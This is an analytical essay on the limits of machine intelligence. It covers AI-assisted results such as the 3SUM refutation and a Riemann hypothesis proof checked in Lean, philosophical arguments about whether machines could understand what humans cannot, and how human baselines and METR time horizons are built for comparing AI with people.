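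Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted the conjecture in October with an algorithm that runs in time proportional to $n^{1.9992}$. Anthropic's model Claude found the algorithm, and the two computer scientists, who had tried similar approaches without success, then simplified and strengthened it. Earlier work had shown how to turn 3SUM into a problem about multiplying long, thin tables of numbers in which only some entries of the answer matter. Claude's method adapts a 1982 multiplication algorithm to skip the steps that aren't needed to compute those entries.

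Ignoring constant factors, the new method is faster than the old one by a factor of

$$\frac{n^2}{n^{1.9992}}=n^{0.0008}$$

For a list of a billion numbers, this saves less than 2 per cent of the work. The list would need about $10^{376}$ numbers for the saving to reach half. The constant factors are also "enormous", so the new method would be slower on any list a computer could store.

The same month, Majdoddin (2026), in *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172 and lossless reductions*, used Claude models to lower the exponent to 1.9945, which would save about 11 per cent of the work on a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, used ChatGPT to find a different method that they could explain in about five pages. It also works for sums of five, seven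 or any larger odd count of numbers, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to do.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved another, more famous conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, it held that for puzzles like the one with the switches, the time needed to solve the hardest ones grows exponentially with their size. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables or clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

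These results show that even when the best human experts fail to find a faster method, one may still exist, so such failures are weak support for a ceiling on machine intelligence. But the results also show that a machine can make a discovery that experts missed for decades and gain almost no practical power from it. A machine could be far better than people at finding algorithms and still solve many everyday problems no faster, if the existing algorithms are already close to the best possible.

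### Unpredictability

In some systems, tiny errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster starts with an error $\varepsilon$ and can tolerate an error up to $\Delta$, the forecast remains useful for a time

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which errors grow. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same fixed amount of time. In 2019 the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that reducing the errors in current starting measurements to a tenth would extend daily weather forecasts by up to five days. A superintelligence with the same instruments might make better use of the data, but it couldn't recover information that nobody had measured.

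Unpredictability would limit a machine less if it could prepare for several possibilities instead of having to predict events exactly. Even if it couldn't forecast a storm a month ahead, for example, it could design better flood defences.

### What escaping each limit would buy

A machine without the limits of living tissue would mainly gain speed, memory and the ability to run as many copies. In Bostrom's terms, these gains support speed and collective superintelligence more than quality superintelligence.

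| Limit | Does a machine escape it? | What escaping it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 watts of power | Yes, if someone pays for the electricity | More computation and more copies |
| Few neurons active at once | Yes, though many models also use only some of their parts | Probably little by itself |
| Slow signals in axons | Yes, up to the speed of light | Faster thought, or a much larger machine with the same delays |
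| Wiring that outgrows the brain | Partly, since large computers also need many connections | Greater size with less loss of efficiency |
| Noise in very small parts | Partly, since engineers can redesign the parts | Smaller and cheaper hardware |
| Evolutionary trade-offs | Mostly, though competing uses of attention may remain | Copies suited to different kinds of work |
| Minimum energy for erasing a bit | No, but current machines are far above it | Nothing soon |
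| Intractable problems | No, if P and NP are different | Fast exact answers to many planning and design problems |
| Conjectured limits, such as the one for 3SUM | Sometimes | Almost nothing practical so far |
| Exponential growth of errors | No, though better measurements help a little | Reliable forecasts much further ahead |

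## Whether a machine could think what no person can understand

Greater speed, more memory and extra copies would help a machine do more of what people already do. A machine that differed in kind would have ideas that people couldn't grasp even with unlimited time, memory and notes. If no such ideas are possible, human level is a natural point on the scale of intelligence, because a mind that reaches it can understand anything that any mind can. If they are possible, there may be another threshold above human level.

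### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. He takes the idea from computers. Early calculating machines could each do only a few kinds of sum, but once engineers had built a machine that could follow any program, it could in principle do every calculation that later computers can. Later machines have only been faster and had more memory. Deutsch thinks human thought made a similar jump. His argument is roughly this:

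1. A general-purpose computer can simulate any physical system, including a brain or a thinking machine.
2. A person with enough paper and time can do any calculation that such a computer can.
3. People can also invent explanations and improve them by criticism, even on subjects that evolution never prepared them for.
4. Only speed and memory limit what those explanations can cover, and people can extend both with notes and computers.
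5. So no mind can understand something that is permanently beyond people.

The second step is the safest. Turing modelled his idealized computer of 1936 on a clerk doing sums on squared paper, so a patient enough clerk can follow any program. But following a program is different from understanding what it does. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of one), and each parameter takes about two arithmetic operations. A person doing one operation a second without sleep would need about 2,300 years to produce a single token, and would still not know why the model produced that one.

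In a related argument from 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a locked room who answers questions in Chinese by looking up symbols in a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. Searle wanted to show that computers don't understand language either. Many philosophers reply that the man and the rulebook together might understand Chinese even though the man does not. This reply doesn't help Deutsch, because if a person worked through a superintelligence's program by hand, the superintelligence might understand an idea that the person did not.

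The argument therefore depends on the fourth step. People have explained how stars shine, which is some evidence for it. Deutsch also thinks that saying part of the world can never be explained is no better than believing in the supernatural. But even if everything has an explanation, there could be some explanations that people can't understand.

It is also unclear which people are universal. Most adults never learn quantum mechanics. Deutsch can answer that they lacked time, teaching or interest, which is surely true of many, but nobody has tested whether every adult could learn it given centuries of teaching. If some never could, universality varies among humans, and a machine could have more of it than any person.

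### Problems, mysteries and closed minds

In the 1970s Noam Chomsky divided open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. He argued that inborn structure limits a creature as well as enabling it. The genes that make an embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings. Whatever lets people form good scientific theories from little evidence probably keeps them from forming others. Similarly, rats can learn many mazes, but he thinks no amount of training would teach them one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction.

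The philosopher Colin McGinn defined the idea in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property or theory. McGinn thinks people are closed to the property of the brain that produces consciousness. He argues that they find experiences only by looking inward and neurons only by studying brains, and that any theory they invent to explain what they see in a brain will only add more physical things. He believes the property that links the brain to consciousness is entirely natural and that another type of mind might understand it.

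Daniel Dennett objected that a rat can't wonder about prime numbers, whereas people can ask how brains produce consciousness and can use language to build new concepts without any obvious limit. This difference is important, but understanding a question doesn't guarantee understanding the answer. A six-year-old can ask why the sky is blue without understanding the physics. McGinn's claim about concepts is also weaker than it looks, because physicists have learned to reason about curved spacetime, which is very unlike anything they perceive.

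The main weakness of both accounts is that people's repeated failure to solve something doesn't show whether it is a mystery or just a hard problem. Machines could make the difference easier to detect. If a machine solved a supposed mystery and taught people the solution, that would show it had only been a hard problem. If the machine's theory kept making correct predictions, but generations of students failed to learn it even with the machine as their tutor, that would be good evidence of closure.

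### Whether an inexplicable answer could be intelligent

Jennings, whose eight modes rule out a difference in kind, also argues that if a machine could not explain an output to people even in principle, the output would not be superior thinking and might just be noise.

The test is sensible as a rule of evidence. Someone who hands over ten thousand pages of symbols and says they are too profound to explain deserves suspicion. But people can often recognise success without an explanation. Nobody has to understand a chess program's moves to see that it wins, and doctors have used many effective drugs without knowing how they worked. No engineer could explain a rocket to a chimpanzee, so if chimpanzees used the test as a definition of intelligence, rocket science would not count as intelligent. Any species could use the definition in this way to treat the limit of its own understanding as the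 limit of intelligence.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede propose a similar condition for mathematics in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They think a proof has to be shareable, be intelligible and give people insight. That may be a good account of what mathematicians want from a proof. But a machine could have conclusive grounds for believing a theorem without producing anything De Toffoli and Duede would call a proof, and finding those grounds could still take great intelligence.

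The words "in principle" also make Jennings's test hard to apply. With enough work, someone can break any valid proof into steps that are each small enough for a person to follow. Every proof would therefore pass the test if the reader had unlimited time, but some would fail if the reader had only a human lifetime.

No computer can calculate a general limit on how long a proof may have to be. Suppose one could calculate $f(n)$, the greatest length that the shortest proof of a provable statement of $n$ symbols can have. It could then find out whether any statement was provable by checking every text up to that length. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can do this for every statement, so no computer can calculate $f(n)$. Some fairly short statements must therefore have enormously long shortest proofs. New axioms can shorten some of these proofs, but within any fixed system,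 a machine that could read a billion times more than a person could check some proofs that no person could finish.

### Reading the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero. For large enough $s$, this function is the sum

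$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

and mathematicians extend it to other values of $s$, including complex numbers. Riemann conjectured that, apart from a well-understood set, all its zeros lie on one vertical line, where the real part of $s$ is ½. If so, the number of primes up to $x$ never differs from a certain smooth estimate by much more than $\sqrt{x}$. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000.

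Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It was 17 million lines long, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes as probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written. No paper accompanied it. A written version ran to 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

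Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a much shorter Lean proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives the proof's length as about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one.

In a 2019 review of 190 studies, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. Suppose a line of Lean has ten words, a printed page has 500, and someone reads for 2,000 hours a year. Reading $W$ words then takes

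$$T=\frac{k\,W}{238\times 60\times 2000}\ \text{years}$$

where $k$ is how many times slower the person reads than usual. Nobody can follow number theory at the speed of a magazine article, so the last column of the table sets $k$ at 100, or about four minutes for each line of Lean.

| Version | Assumed words | At 238 words a minute | A hundred times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof, 17 million lines | 170 million | 6 years | 600 years |
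| Written version, 60,000 pages | 30 million | 1 year | 105 years |
| Shorter Lean proof, readable edition | 3 million | 210 hours | 10.5 years |
| Shorter Lean proof, compact edition | 760,000 | 53 hours | 2.7 years |

These are rough estimates. The Lean figures would be half as large with five words to a line instead of ten, and the factor of 100 is a guess. A shorter proof isn't necessarily easier to understand, which is presumably why the readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one.

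Even so, at the slower pace nobody could finish the original in a lifetime, while the compact edition would take less time than most doctorates. Within five days, the same theorem had a proof that a person could finish reading. If "in principle" means "within a human life", whether people can understand a result depends on the best explanation anyone has found so far. A result may therefore be within human understanding even if a machine's proof of it is too long for anyone to finish reading.

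### What mathematicians have understood

Checking the proof was quick. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the day after its release. The certificate covered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independently written checking program accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

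None of these checks required anyone to know how the proof worked. Experts had to read the statement of the theorem carefully, but the computer could check the 17 million lines. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard's summary: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results announced on the same day by how well people had "digested" them, with the Riemann proof as the least digested. After a very early look, he said it seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a set of deep connections between number theory and other fields.

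Within days, mathematicians had outlined the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two better-understood steps. The first two parts concern a quantity $G(x)$, which combines sums over the primes up to $x$ after subtracting their expected size.

1. The hard estimate shows that $G(x)\le x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$ throughout certain stretches of the number line, which can start as far out as one likes. Here $\varepsilon$ can be any small positive number.
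2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of Riemann's line, $G(x)$ would have to exceed that bound somewhere in those stretches. So there is no such zero.
3. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs every zero to the left of the line with one to the right. So there are none on the left either.

The second and third steps use methods that number theorists know well, but the first is much harder to explain. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with the help of several AI models, derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality of this kind. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a short derivation posted on 2 December, also leaves the main arithmetic bound unproved. So after about two weeks, mathematicians could explain why the Riemann hypothesis follows from the estimate,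 but could not fully explain in ordinary mathematical language why the estimate is true.

Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for Thorne's talk. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the proof's ideas.

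The proof is weak evidence that machine thought differs in kind from human thought. The neuroscientist Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by searching further ahead than a person could. If this is right, Claude's advantage was that it could combine more mathematics and try more routes than a person could. The comparison is provisional, because an unfamiliar idea would most likely be in the part of the proof that people understand least.

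Mathematicians had trouble holding long arguments in their heads well before AI could write them. Quanta Magazine (2021) describes how Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, finished a proof so convoluted that he doubted he could ever reconstruct it mentally. He asked Buzzard whether Lean could check it. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups fills tens of thousands of pages by about a hundred authors, and probably nobody has read them all. A community can understand a proof that is too long for any one member, so producing a proof that no single person can understand is a much lower bar for a machine than producing one that people can't understand even together.

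### The Jacobian counterexample

Another result of 2026 was also very hard to find, but it is easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is about maps that use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another. A simple example is

$$(x,\,y)\ \mapsto\ (x,\ y+x^2)$$

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches area or volume near each point. For this map the determinant is 1 everywhere, and a map of the same type, $(x,y)\mapsto(x,\,y-x^2)$, undoes it. Keller conjectured that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some map of the same type undoes the original.

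By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A reader can check a counterexample by multiplying out the map's Jacobian determinant to see that it is constant, then showing that the map sends two different points to the same place. Such a map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to two. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao wrote that the example was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

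Mathematicians had tried and failed for generations to settle both conjectures. A student can check the Jacobian counterexample by hand, whereas checking the original Riemann proof took a computer. But the student's calculation shows only that this particular map violates the conjecture. Even here, checking the result is easier than understanding why such a map exists or how anyone could have found it.

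A computer can also check a different argument from the one people read. OpenAI published a written proof and a computer-checked Lean proof of its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Torres summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two proofs don't correspond. So a reader who understood the written proof would not have understood the one the computer checked.

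Discovering a result, checking it and understanding it can therefore differ in difficulty, and a machine can surpass people at one without surpassing them at the others. Claude helped find a proof that had eluded the best mathematicians for 167 years, but Alpöge released it only in Lean because, as Landymore quotes him, "I can't produce anything readable anyway". Tao, quoted by McBurnett, thinks mathematicians should put more weight on giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". By that standard, a machine could find proofs far faster than anyone and still explain them much less well than a competent lecturer.

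## How human baselines are made and how they mislead

A claim that a machine has passed human level usually depends on a human baseline, the score that a sample of people got on the same test. Mathematicians' failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years already shows how hard it is for people, but most tasks have no such record. Whoever makes a baseline has to decide which people to test, what to pay them, how much time and help to allow, and how to combine their answers into one score.

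### How researchers produce a human score

Researchers often test whoever is easy to find, such as the graduate students, collaborators and online workers mentioned in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). A very large sample can be unrepresentative too. ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, has results from nearly 97,000 people in 199 countries, but most were students, the average age was 26 and about three-quarters lived in the United States.

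Pay affects how hard people try. An online worker who gets a flat fee earns most per hour by clicking through quickly, so experimenters often add questions to check that people are paying attention and drop anyone who fails too many. This makes sense for measuring what attentive people can do. But nobody drops a model's careless answers, so the human score leaves out a kind of mistake that the machine's score includes.

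Published reports rarely give details of how their human baselines were made. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 reports on tests in which a model answers questions about an image. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took the test. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The experiments may have been careful, but readers can't tell what the scores mean.

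A 2025 review of human baselines by Kevin Wei and colleagues found other common faults. As Romero and colleagues summarize it, samples were small or chosen for convenience, people and models answered different sets of questions, and reports gave no measure of uncertainty. With small samples, that uncertainty can be large. If ten people average 80 per cent with a standard deviation of 15 points, the true average for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 91 per cent, so a model that scores 85 might be above or below it.

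*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, addresses most of these gaps. Under the standard, a developer that uses a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what resources they had and how it summarized their scores.

The human score also depends on how the experimenter combines people's answers, which is easy to overlook. Suppose five people answer each question, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. Their average score is 70 per cent. If the experimenter takes the majority's answer as the human answer, the human score is 84 per cent. If a question counts as solved when anyone gets it right, the score is 99.8 per cent. A model that scores 80 per cent is above human level by the first method and below it by the other two.

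### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, the ability a person has, from performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. A human baseline measures performance, but people who say a machine has passed human level are usually talking about competence.

Kang and colleagues took 960 questions from ten existing tests of image understanding and reduced each to two possible answers. Participants saw some images for as long as they liked and others for 80 milliseconds, which is enough to get the gist of a scene but generally too short to move the eyes. In half the conditions, they read the question before the image appeared.

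| Time to view the image | When the question appeared | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | Only after the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% |
| Unlimited | Only after the image | 75.8% |
| Unlimited | Before and after | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models that took the same test, 13 beat people in the first condition but only 6 did in the last. The people's eyesight and knowledge were the same in all four conditions. The last condition is the fairest comparison because a model also gets the question with the image and can use the image for as long as it runs.

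Even that condition understates what people can do. On V*, a test about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95 per cent. Kang and colleagues' participants got at most 60.6 per cent, when guessing would have given 50. They saw each image at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, so many of the details may have been too small to see. On one question from V*, 13 of 14 models of the most common type were right, but no more than two people in any condition were, a result that might have been reversed if people could have zoomed in.

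Unequal conditions can also make a machine look worse than it is. Human participants usually get instructions and a few practice rounds. A model given only the question may fail because it misinterprets the task. It may also do badly because of its setup, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only its notes. The opposite error is to compare a model trained on thousands of similar questions with a person who has never seen one.

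Testing people and programs under identical conditions is not always fair. The UK Biobank health study gives people two minutes for 13 reasoning questions. That limit would hardly affect a program that writes hundreds of words a second, but it is a large part of what makes the test hard for people. Whether to keep it depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer who needs answers in two minutes should keep it, but a researcher who wants to know which questions people can solve should remove it.

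### One score and four reference groups

A well-made baseline still measures only the people who were tested. GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions with four possible answers each. Romero and colleagues report that experts average about 70 per cent on questions in their field and that leading models had reached 85 to 88 per cent. Those model scores are out of date, but a model that scores 86 per cent is a useful example.

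Most adults would score little better than the 25 per cent they could get by guessing, so the model scores far above them. It also scores clearly above the average expert.

The best individual's ability is harder to estimate, because the top score in a group depends partly on luck. Suppose a hundred experts are equally good, each with a 70 per cent chance of getting any question right, and each answers 60 questions. By chance alone, the top scorer would get about 85 per cent. On a second test, that expert would most likely score about 70 per cent. Testing a thousand such experts would produce an even higher "best human" score, even though none of them was more able.

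Teams do better than their members. If experts each have a 70 per cent chance of being right, make their mistakes independently and decide by majority vote, a team of five would be right 84 per cent of the time and a team of seven 87 per cent.

| Reference group | Approximate score | A model that scores 86 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Average adults | Little above 25% | Far above |
| Average expert | 70% | Above |
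| Luckiest of 100 equally good experts | 85% | About level |
| Seven experts who vote | 87% | Slightly below |

Real experts tend to make some of the same mistakes, so voting would help them less than this. But a team could also discuss the questions, look things up and run software, which would probably help more than voting. With a week and a good library, seven experts might well score above 90 per cent. The same model is superhuman, human-level or subhuman depending on whom the report compares it with. A headline about "beating humans" could honestly refer to either of the first two rows.

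### A scale based on everyone alive

Romero and colleagues want to replace these incompatible baselines with a single reference group, the population of the world. Their method has four steps.

1. They collect questions from five sources that record how many people got each one right. One source is PISA, which tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries. Another is TIMSS, which tests school mathematics and science.
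2. A language model follows written rubrics to rate each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 dimensions, such as logical reasoning, attention, social understanding and knowledge of the natural sciences.
3. A language model reads the question, the share of the sample that got it right and a description of the sample. It then estimates what share of the world's population would succeed under similar exam conditions.
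4. A formula converts that share into a level of difficulty.

One PISA question gives a formula relating a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace, and asks how fast he walks if his pace is 0.80 metres. Nineteen per cent of the 15-year-olds got it right. To convert that figure into an estimate for the whole population, the language model has to allow for adults who have forgotten their algebra, people who never had much schooling, young children, and old people whose abilities have declined.

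If $p$ is the share of the world's population that would succeed, the level is

$$L=-\log_B(p)$$

where $B$ is the base of the scale. With $B=10$, a question that half of all people can answer has a level of $-\log_{10}(0.5)\approx0.30$. A question that one person in a hundred can answer has a level of $-\log_{10}(0.01)=2$. Each step up the scale means that a tenth as many people succeed. The scale combines the two kinds described earlier. The rubrics rate what a question demands, as a criterion-referenced scale does, and the population then determines how big each step is.

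A base of 10 did not suit every dimension. For each dimension, Romero and colleagues took the questions that demanded it more than any other and measured how quickly the estimated share of people who succeeded fell as the ratings rose. The base came to about 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes, 5 for knowledge, and only 1.6 for comprehension. Going up three levels would therefore divide the number of people who succeed by about 4 in comprehension and by about 33,000 in volume. Without this correction, a machine's "level 4" in comprehension would look as impressive as its "level 4" in volume. For social understanding, people appeared to do slightly better on questions with higher ratings, probably because there were too few hard questions for a good estimate.

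The third step is the weakest, because nobody has given these tests to a random sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues checked it on a smaller scale. They gave language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people or a single country, and asked for the success rate of the whole sample, which the researchers already knew. The last column of the table shows the error from using the subgroup's own rate instead.

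| Test | Average error of the language models | Average error with no adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3–4 points | 6.8 points |
| PISA | 9–11 points | Not given |
| TIMSS | 12–16 points | 12.9 points |

The models roughly halved the error on ICAR. On TIMSS, two of the five models barely improved on doing nothing, and the other three made the estimates worse. Success also depended on the country. The models' estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the real results in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but only 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, where they were almost no help in predicting which questions were hard.

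Romero and colleagues regard this as a predictable effect of cultural distance that better calibration could reduce. They may be right, but most of the world's people live outside the countries where the method worked. Estimating results for the whole world also requires more extrapolation than estimating a sample's results from part of it.

Small errors matter most at the top of the scale. If the true share is 50 per cent and the estimate is off by 4 percentage points, the level changes by less than 0.04, but if the true share is 5 per cent, the same error could put the level anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.0. A comparison with exceptional people is therefore much less reliable than a comparison with ordinary people.

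It is also odd to let language models estimate the human norm when the purpose is to compare them with people. If the models share an error about what people find difficult, that error becomes part of the scale. Romero and colleagues answer a related charge of circularity by comparing their scale to a unit of length defined by the average human foot, which can be used to measure both feet and everything else. This is a good defence of using people to fix the unit, but defining the foot that way would still require measuring some feet rather than guessing their average length.

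A world average can also be a low standard, because it includes babies and people with dementia. A machine could pass it and still do worse than most healthy adults. Romero and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest placing particular groups, such as educated students, on the same scale.

### Measuring tasks in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure based on this, called the time horizon. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is likely to complete half the time. It doesn't measure the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter.

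According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the experts are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if three people finish in two, four and eight hours, the task counts as a four-hour task. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which in simplified form is

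$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the model's 50 per cent horizon and $k$ describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the chance of success is one half. If $k$ is 0.86, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that take people about two hours.

Hours are easier to understand than a score on an unfamiliar test, but they predict a model's success only roughly. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard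 for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The human times are uncertain too. If a fourth person gives up on the task above after eight hours, METR leaves that attempt out of its average, although the person would have needed more than eight hours. Counting it would raise the task's length to more than 4.7 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for such failures raises models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But METR points out that its experts lack the background people have in their own jobs, so its times are probably too long for someone who knows the project.

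These errors affect the trend much less than they affect the horizons themselves. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon changes by that factor, and the time it takes for horizons to double stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

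Recent models are too capable for METR's tasks to measure their horizons precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Understanding AI, METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't to estimate its horizon, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The tasks can show that a stronger model's horizon is longer than 16 hours, but not how much longer.

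Human baselines are hard to measure for long tasks, partly because it is expensive to pay professionals to spend days on a test. When METR (2026) expanded its collection, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had measured human times for only five of them, and it had to rely on estimates for the rest. The baseline is therefore least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most in judging the strongest models.

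In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks are not marked automatically, so people have to supply the standard for a good answer as well as the baseline.

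METR has always warned that its tasks are tidier than real work, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any eight-hour job. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80 per cent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because the companies' tasks differ from METR's and their employees already know the projects. Even so, the difference is too large to treat a time horizon as the amount of a professional's ordinary work that a machine could take over.

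### Testing people and machines together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to pitting machines against people in the first place. Researchers usually treat a problem as solved when a machine working alone beats people working alone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this encourages developers to build replacements for workers and to neglect skills such as asking good questions and admitting uncertainty. They would rather measure how much more a person can achieve with a machine's help.

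People can get better results with a less accurate model if it shows which of its answers are doubtful. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time but gives no sign of which answers are wrong, so its user catches none of the mistakes. Another is right only 85 per cent of the time but flags the other 15 per cent as doubtful, and its user corrects two-thirds of those. The second model and its user get 95 per cent right, compared with 90 for the first pair, yet a test of the models alone would rank the first higher. Results also depend on how people use a model. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study in which non-experts produced work closer to experts' quality when a language model commented on their drafts, while letting the model write the drafts made experts' work worse.

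Kulveit and colleagues suggest a first test that gives real software problems to people alone, models alone, and people and models working together, either at the same time or in turns. This would cost much more than running a model on a fixed set of questions, and the results would depend on how well the participants use AI. They propose using simulated people for early trials, but accept that these may not reproduce real people's biases, tiredness and variety. Romero and colleagues' method has a similar weakness because it also uses a language model in place of people whom nobody has tested.

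Their proposal would supplement tests of machines alone. It is mainly an argument about what developers should aim for, and a machine's solo wins over people would still count. But team tests could also show whether people still add anything to a model's work, which separate scores can't. If engineers working with a model solve more problems than the model does alone, they are still contributing, even if the model outscores every one of them. If adding a skilled engineer makes no difference or makes the results worse, the model has surpassed those engineers in a way that matters to an employer.

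## Measuring what lies beyond the best human

On the scale that Romero and colleagues propose, the level of a task depends on the share of the world's population that could do it. If only one person in about 8 billion can do a task, its level in base 10 is

$$L=-\log_{10}\left(\frac{1}{8\times10^{9}}\right)\approx 9.9$$

If nobody can do a task, the share is zero, and since zero has no logarithm, the task has no finite level. The scale therefore can't separate a machine that can barely do one such task from a machine that can do a thousand much harder ones.

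The figure of 9.9 depends on how many people are alive. In 1800, when there were about a billion, the top of the scale would have been 9.0. The figure also depends on the base, which differs between abilities. With the bases that Romero and colleagues calculated, the scale ends at about 6.6 for volume and nearly 50 for comprehension.

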